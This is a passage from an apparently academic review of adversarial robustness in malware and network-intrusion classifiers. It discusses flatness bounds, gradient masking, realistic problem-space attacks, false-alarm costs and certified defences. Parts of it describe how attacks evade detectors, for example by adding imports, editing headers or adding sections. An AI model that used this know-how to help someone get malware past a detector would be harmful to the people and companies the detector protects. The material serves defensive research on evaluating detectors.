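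The argument supports pictures of input space more than it supports weight loss landscapes. Variation measures how far the features move when the input changes, and a developer can estimate it with the training attack alone. The bound does not include flatness around the weights. Low variation is not enough by itself, since a detector that gives every file the same score has zero variation.

For malware, the bound is weak even in a favourable case. Let $S$ contain every version of a file with at most 50 added imports, and let $T$ be the full feasible set. If the file starts with 100 imports, 22,661 others can be added. Any change within $T$ can be split into at most 454 changes of no more than 50 imports each, so with linear features the variation over $T$ is at most 454 times the variation over $S$. A feature that counts imports almost reaches this limit.

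The bound also does not address the failure of the dFGSM model. Dai and colleagues call an attacker "foreseen" if every change the attacker can make was already in the training set $S$, and Grosse's attack is foreseen in this sense. They rightly treat foreseen attackers as harmless when the worst loss over $S$ is low, but dFGSM training never established that this loss was low.

### What flatness can guarantee around an input

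Theoretical work since 2024 has clarified how much flatness can protect a model. Attacks on undefended networks often end in flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) tested whether hardening a network prevents this.

Walter and colleagues measured the sharpness of the last layer at the attacked image after every step of PGD, on CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with pixel limits between 1/255 and 8/255. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 12/255, sharpness on the networks with small training limits rose and then fell, as it does on undefended networks, but later. On networks with training limits above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions. But a 50-step attack with a limit of 24/255 moved images into flat, misclassified regions of these networks too, so adversarial training had pushed the flat regions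 further away without removing them. An attack three times as large as any used in training is a harsh test for an image classifier, but less so for a malware classifier, because the attacker has no limit on the number of additions.

In their later paper, Walter and colleagues estimate how much protection flatness can give. For inputs of length at most 1, they bound the rise in loss after a change of length $\delta$ by

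$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3\,k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the sharpness of the last layer, $L$ is the most that the features can change per unit of change in the input, $r$ is the smallest length of a feature vector, and $k$ and $m$ are the numbers of classes and features. Flatness affects only the first term. Even with $\kappa=0$, the second term reaches a tolerance of $\epsilon$ at

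$$\delta=\frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\epsilon}{k\,m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The malware detectors have two classes and 300 units in their last hidden layer. Dividing the import vectors by $\sqrt{22{,}761}\approx151$ makes them short enough for the bound to apply, and adding one import then moves a file by about 0.0066. With $r=1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the guaranteed distance is at most 0.16 if $L=1$ and 0.0016 if $L=10$. With $L=10$, the guarantee does not cover even one added import, however flat the model is. Both papers conclude that flatness must be combined with a smooth feature extractor.

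An experiment in the later paper casts doubt on ranking models by flatness. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors between 0.25 and 50, which changed the model's sharpness without retraining. Larger factors flattened the loss around the images and reduced its rise along a very short attack, with a Euclidean length of 0.025. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant up to a certain point and then rose sharply. If any bias terms are multiplied by the same factor, all these versions agree on the class of every input, attacked or not, despite large differences in flatness.

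Opazo's objection to the bound, that it ignores the slope of the loss at individual inputs, also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images and moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the amount calculated from curvature alone. In 24.43% of cases, the loss rose beyond the chosen tolerance of 0.1 within the radius calculated from curvature to be safe.

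Opazo's corrected bound held every time. It covers every attack within its radius, including unknown ones, but it quickly becomes loose. For changes of 1%, the median bound was 38 times the actual rise. Applying it to real inputs would also require a proven limit on how far an input change can move the features, which is the same quantity $L$ that dominates Walter and colleagues' result.

Experiments could still show that flatness helps in practice where theory doesn't guarantee it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a clean test because it trains only on unaltered inputs, so every attack is held out. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) reports that SAM gives more robustness than ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024)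 also finds that SAM alone improves robustness.

This is evidence that seeking flatness can help against attacks not used in training. However, ordinary training is a weak baseline, since undefended networks keep almost no accuracy under standard attacks. Wei and colleagues recommend SAM only as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training under certain requirements. Yoo and Yoon's mixed results are another reason for caution, as their flatter models resisted Euclidean changes better but pixel-bounded changes no better. No one seems to have published a systematic test of flatness-trained models on whole families of unfamiliar changes, such as warps or fog.

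### An experiment that could settle the question

Malware detectors would suit a blind test of the pictures because they are small enough to train in large numbers. The experimenters could vary the training attack, the number of attack steps, the architecture and whether to use flatness or variation penalties, and train each combination from two random initializations. They should keep only models that resist their own training attack, since the evasion rate under that attack is enough to identify the rest. They should also include copies of some models with the last layer multiplied by ten, which a sound diagnostic would score the same as the originals.

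The training attacks and the files for the pooled-attack pictures would come from the known attacks, including the four in-house ones and Grosse's. The held-out attacks should come from different families. One could add imports in groups, as GRAMS does, another could copy the whole import list of a popular benign program, and a third could remove imports as well as add them. Nobody should run the held-out attacks until every picture has been scored.

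Several readers would score the unlabelled pictures by a rule fixed in advance. A program would calculate flatness, distance to the boundary and variation for the same models, to show whether the readers' scores add any information to these measurements.

The comparison with direct tests has to use the same information on both sides. An own-attack picture competes with the evasion rate under the training attack, and a pooled-attack picture with a plain cross-attack score, such as the share of files that at least one known attack gets past the detector. The question is whether the picture improves the prediction of held-out evasion once that score is available. A partial correlation measures this:

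$$r_{ph\cdot c}=\frac{r_{ph}-r_{pc}\,r_{ch}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pc}^2)(1-r_{ch}^2)}},$$

where $p$ is the picture's score for vulnerability, $c$ is the cross-attack score and $h$ is the evasion rate under held-out attacks. Suppose the picture has a correlation of 0.6 with held-out evasion, which looks impressive by itself. If the cross-attack score has a correlation of 0.8 with held-out evasion and 0.75 with the picture, the numerator is $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$, and the picture adds nothing.

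About 50 independently designed models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 at the 5% significance level, ten times as many as Huang and colleagues pictured. Finding a correlation would matter most for the own-attack pictures, because a developer can draw them before having any other attack. A developer who can draw a pooled-attack picture already has the attacks needed to compute the cross-attack score.

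## What the diagnostics can support for a security-critical classifier

In a blind test, the experimenters choose the held-out attacks in advance. A malware author can wait until a detector is in use, study it, and then choose or design an attack for that particular model. If $E_A(\theta)$ is the evasion rate of attack $A$ against a model with weights $\theta$, the figure that matters against such an opponent is

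$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}E_A(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack the opponent could mount, including ones that nobody has written yet. For the rFGSM detector, the five attacks that Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran had an average evasion rate of 12.1% and a highest rate of 35.0%, and GRAMS later did better still against a newly trained rFGSM model.

Even a detector with a low evasion rate gives limited protection if the attacker can run it privately. At a rate of 5.9%, about one file in 17 gets through, and the attacker can send out only that one.

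Researchers disagree about how much an attacker will know. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has perfect knowledge of the classifier but no influence on its training. *Burning the Adversarial Bridges* (Abusnaina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls such access unrealistic for malware detection. However, it also describes lightweight detectors that run on users' own computers. It is hard to stop an attacker from at least testing files against such a detector.

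More knowledge does not always make an attack stronger, either. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) calls it a flawed practice to assume that an attack with perfect knowledge represents the worst case. Such an attack does so only if its search uses that knowledge well.

An adaptive attack is one designed around the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks in their own evaluations.

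### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation, or because the gradient doesn't help the attack find one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it can make a model look robust in visual diagnostics even though it is no harder to fool than before.

Suppose a classifier multiplies its single feature by a weight of 1 and gives the right answer when the result is positive. The input is 1, and the attacker may move it by up to 1.5. The logistic loss has a slope of −0.27 at that point, so FGSM steps to −0.5, which the classifier gets wrong. Now multiply the weight by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, but the slope becomes

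$$-\frac{1000}{1+e^{1000}},$$

which a computer rounds to zero. FGSM moves in the direction of the slope's sign, and zero has none, so it returns the original input with a loss of zero. The classifier still gets −0.5 wrong, and a search that simply tried a few values would find it.

A loss progression plot for this attack would be a flat line at zero. A landscape plot would look flat too, because cutting the weight by 99% still leaves a score of 10 and a loss of about 0.00005. The same cut in the original classifier raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. If the attack used in adversarial training fails this way, the training loss falls without any gain in robustness.

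Real models can mask their gradients in other ways, such as a rounding step with no useful derivative, or randomness that changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences. Seven relied on such effects, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. For example, where a defence contained a step without a derivative, they substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

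They also listed warning signs an evaluator can check for: a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one, an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, or allowing larger changes does not make an attack more successful.

The malware results contain a similar anomaly. Against the dFGSM model, Grosse's attack succeeds almost every time with at most 50 added imports, while dFGSM, which can add any number, rarely does. Vanished gradients are an unlikely cause. Let $p$ be the detector's probability that a file is benign and $m$ its margin in favour of "malicious". With two classes,

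$$\nabla L=-p\,\nabla m,\qquad \nabla\log p=-(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

The first gradient guides dFGSM and the second guides an attack on the benign output, and both point in the same direction. Unless numerical rounding reduces one of them to zero, both attacks start from the same information about the file. The attacks probably differ in how they use it, since dFGSM changes thousands of features at once and Grosse's attack recomputes the gradient after each addition.

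*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns such checks into a debugging procedure. It classifies the ways a gradient-based attack can go wrong, defines six indicators that a program can compute during the attack, and suggests a fix for each problem. Some of the failures are programming mistakes. For instance, an attack may pass through an adversarial example but return a later point that the model classifies correctly, so the evaluator records a success for the defence.

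### A model that looks robust to one kind of search

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) measured how large the error can be for security classifiers, using detectors of phishing pages and malicious network traffic. One of the models was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf, so small changes to the input usually don't change the output.

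The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring the loss. Within a leaf the loss stays constant, so the estimated gradient is zero. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, while HopSkipJump searches for the decision boundary using only the model's predicted labels. Rajhans and Khawarev limited how far each attack could change every feature, varied that limit from zero to 0.3 standard deviations, and averaged the accuracy over the limits. The table shows the results for XGBoost in percent.

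| Dataset | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.1 | 98.0 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | 97.4 | 88.6 | 29.9 | 80.6 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 99.8 | 97.3 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.9 | 99.7 | 43.8 | 89.4 |

The gap between ZOO and Square Attack still averaged more than 50 points in a repeat of the experiment with five random seeds. On the phishing data, lengthening ZOO's search from 20 to 200 steps did not change the result.

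The ranking of attacks also depends on the model. Against a random forest on UNSW-NB15, average accuracy was 80.6% under ZOO, 84.4% under HopSkipJump and 18.4% under Square Attack, so gradient-free attacks are not necessarily strong. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree-based models and advise reporting robustness under the strongest attack available.

They then added inputs altered by Square Attack to the training data and retrained the phishing detector. XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 37.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy under ZOO fell from 97.7% to 92.8%. Someone who tested only with ZOO would have chosen the original model, despite its much lower accuracy under Square Attack.

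One-step FGSM reduced their neural network's accuracy more than ten-step PGD did, which is a classic warning sign. On UNSW-NB15, average accuracy was 71.3% under FGSM and 76.1% under PGD with a step size of 0.01. Raising the step size to 0.1 lowered accuracy under PGD to 67.4%. They attribute the anomaly to PGD's projection back into the feasible set. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest limit, so the attack could not reach most of the set it was meant to search.

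These tests are also limited because the attacks change each feature independently, producing some network records that could not occur in real traffic.

### Feature vectors and working files

Searching a feasible set thoroughly helps little if the set is wrong. For a program $z$ with feature vector $x$, let $S(x)$ be the altered feature vectors that an evaluator allows, and $R(z)$ the vectors of all the working variants of $z$ that an attacker could make. If $R(z)$ lies inside $S(x)$, a detector that resists everything in $S(x)$ also resists all of those variants, though it may lose accuracy by resisting vectors that no file can have. If some of $R(z)$ lies outside $S(x)$, results on $S(x)$ don't show whether the detector resists the variants in that part.

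*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a realistic attack requires. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must keep its behaviour, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender applies first. The paper's automated attack took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious program into a variant that evaded a hardened classifier.

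*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives three reasons why it is difficult to turn a feature vector back into a program: a vector does not determine a unique program, the altered program must still work, and a valid change to the file can unintentionally change other features.

Those side effects rule out many vectors. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of network traffic, where the total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. If there are four connections of 100 bytes each, an attack that changes only the total, to 430, produces a vector that no real traffic could have. None of the examples that PGD produced for the paper's botnet detector satisfied the constraints.

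The import vectors in the MIT study have no totals to keep consistent, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered the vectors without building the corresponding files. Some combinations of imports may not yield a program that runs. Their add-only rule also excludes removals that an author with the source code could make.

Abusnaina and colleagues describe how an attacker without the source code can still change header values, fill unused space or add whole sections to a finished file. Many such changes leave the list of imports unchanged, so they would not affect a detector that reads only imports but might affect one that reads the raw bytes. The relevant feasible set therefore depends on both the detector's features and the attacker's abilities.

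### Whether hardening carries over to realistic attacks

Realistic attacks are slow. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which alters a Windows program and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds. They therefore tested on three tasks whether hardening a model with unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, protects it against realistic attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each model classified correctly under the realistic attack. The last column shows how similar the unrealistic and realistic changes are in direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

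| Task | No hardening | Cheap attack in training | Realistic attack in training | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 | 0.39 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 0.89 |

Protection carried over fully for botnet traffic, partly for text and hardly at all for malware. Quadrupling the number of quickly generated malware examples made no difference. MoEvA2, an attack that met every constraint the team could check but did not guarantee a working program, did not help either. Accuracy stayed at 75.75%, although MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED.

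Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. Direction alone poorly predicts how much they protect, since the directional similarities for botnet traffic and film reviews are almost equal. The malware comparison also doesn't separate realism from the size of the change, because AIMED moved files much further than the other attacks did. The malware detector was a random forest that the team retrained once on a fixed set of altered files, which is weaker than adversarial training.

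Their study shows that separate clusters in a t-SNE map don't necessarily mean that hardening against one attack will fail against another. The method arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. In maps of the attacked botnet examples, the PGD examples always formed separate clusters from the realistic ones, and the distance between the clusters changed with the settings. PGD hardening still blocked the realistic attack completely.

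Bostani and colleagues found that realistic training examples can also fail to protect against another realistic attack. They hardened a neural network that detects Android malware with PK-Greedy, a realistic attack that uses full knowledge of the model. This raised accuracy by 63.6% against PK-Greedy but by 0.3% against EvadeDroid, a realistic attack that needs no knowledge of the model. Hardening with JSMA, which alters feature vectors without checking that the app would work, raised accuracy by 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

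The outcome depended on the feature set. With a smaller and denser one, hardening with EvadeDroid protected the neural network well against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues attribute this to EvadeDroid's training examples, which changed many of the features that both attacks later exploited.

They also tested whether models with smoother decision boundaries are more robust. They measured roughness as how often a model classified random points near a training file differently from the file itself. Among nine hardened models, the smoothest had a roughness of 0.13 and classified only 18.8% of attacked files correctly. Three linear models with a roughness between 0.26 and 0.31 classified 74.6% to 77.6% correctly, and three neural networks with a roughness above 0.8 classified 55.7% to 58.6% correctly. The models belong to three families, so other differences could hide a weak relationship,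 but smoothness isn't enough to rank the models by robustness.

Lucas and colleagues report better results for a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They used three attacks that preserve a program's behaviour: IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones, Disp moves code elsewhere in the file, and Kreuk adds bytes that the program never executes. For each attack, they trained the network on versions that took less computation, then tested it with up to 200 rounds of the attack on 100 malicious files.

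In the best cases, hardening reduced the success rate of Disp from 90% to 5%, of IPR from 26% to 6% and of Kreuk from 84% to 30%. It also reduced the success of attacks not used in training by up to 65%. Training on random versions of the same changes helped much less. For example, Disp still succeeded 78% of the time after training on random Disp changes, compared with 13% after training on changes chosen to mislead the model.

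One of their training methods altered the most influential bytes without keeping the program functional, and it gave some robustness to all three attacks. Together with the JSMA result, this suggests that training examples can be useful even if they aren't working files. Test files do need to work, because otherwise a measured evasion may not correspond to any threat.

### The cost in false alarms

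Hardening can also make a detector flag more harmless files. Suppose a company scans 100 malicious files and 9,900 benign ones. The rFGSM model, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%, would raise about 1,168 false alarms, compared with about 812 for the undefended model, whose rate is 8.2%. The table applies Al-Dujaili and colleagues' rates for all six models to the same files. Its last column assumes that every malware author uses whichever of the five attacks works best against each model.

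| Model | False alarms | Malicious files caught, no attack | Caught under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 812 | 91.9 | 0.3 |
| dFGSM | 950 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| rFGSM | 1,168 | 94.3 | 65.0 |
| BGA | 812 | 92.4 | 31.6 |
| BCA | 901 | 92.4 | 0.5 |
| Grosse | 426 | 86.0 | 30.7 |

Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altered malicious files can resemble benign ones, so a model that learns to flag them also flags more benign files. On the 3,800 benign test files, the false positive rates of the rFGSM and undefended models differ by about five standard errors. The choice of test files is unlikely to explain that difference, though each model comes from a single training run.

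The rFGSM model raises about 356 more false alarms than the BGA model. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how many malware authors attack the detector. If none do, the rFGSM model catches 1.9 more malicious files, which is about 188 extra false alarms per additional file caught. If all of them use the most effective known attack, it catches 33.4 more, or about 11 extra false alarms per additional file. Landscapes and decision maps don't show what share of malware authors will attack or how much it costs to investigate an alarm.

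A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false-positive rate before counting the malware it misses. Lucas and colleagues use a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about ten false alarms among the 9,900 benign files. At that rate, their original model detected 96% of unaltered malware, and training on Disp lowered that by only about one percentage point. But when they trained on Kreuk examples with all three limits on added bytes, detection fell to 17%.

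### Decisions that a picture can inform

A visual diagnostic can justify holding back a model once an ordinary test confirms the weakness the diagnostic suggests. Rejecting a sound model by mistake leads to another training run, which is less harmful than letting malware through by approving a bad one.

Pictures also help the developer choose which attack to try next, where a mistake wastes only computing time. A loss progression curve that stays at exactly zero suggests a masked gradient, so the developer can try an attack that uses only the model's scores. The attack needs more steps if the curve is still rising at the last step, and more restarts if results differ widely between starting points.

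A plot can help explain why an attack succeeded. For the dFGSM model, a developer could take a file that Grosse's attack got past the detector, add the attack's new imports one at a time, and plot the detector's benign probability after each. If the probability climbs from the first addition, dFGSM missed an evasion that was easy to find. If it stays near zero for many additions and then jumps, the early steps gave a search little signal to follow.

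The explanations that security analysts see alongside an alert need the same caution. Many tools use SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Rajhans and Khawarev measured how these shares move under attack. Let $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ be their average change when the attacker's limit is $\varepsilon$. The stability score is

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon.$$

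A model scores 0.5 if its explanations change steadily from zero as the input change grows, and near zero if they jump to the maximum at the smallest input change. On the phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.111 under ZOO and the random forest scored 0.287. ZOO barely changed XGBoost's predictions, but it did change the explanations an analyst would have read. The score reflects only the shape of the curve, so a model whose explanations change ten times as much can get the same score.

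None of this is enough to approve a detector for deployment. That decision requires results from adaptive attacks on working files, the false-positive rate at the threshold the company will use, and an estimate of the harm each kind of error would cause.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no member of a stated feasible set changes the model's answer, so it holds whichever search the attacker uses. One well-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$ under the noise, then with two classes no change shorter than

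$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter it. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since the developer estimates $p$ from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

This certificate covers only small changes to malware. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the safe distance is 1.16, which covers one added import but not two. Covering 50 additions at the same $p$ would require noise of at least 3.04, about three times the difference between an absent feature and a present one. Covering every allowed version of a file with 100 imports would require noise of about 65.

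A detector can do better if its design matches the add-only rule. Suppose its maliciousness score $s$ never falls when a file gains an import. Every allowed version $\bar x$ of a file $x$ contains all the original imports, so

$$s(\bar x)\ge s(x).$$

If the detector catches a program with 100 imports, it catches all $2^{22{,}661}$ versions that an add-only attack could produce from it. Its evasion rate under any add-only attack therefore equals its miss rate without an attack.

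The drawback is that the detector can't treat any import as evidence that a file is harmless. Abusnaina and colleagues, who credit the use of such features to Incer, report that using them greatly reduces detection performance. The proof also depends on the add-only rule. If a malware author rewrites the source code and removes an import, the score can fall, and the certificate no longer applies.
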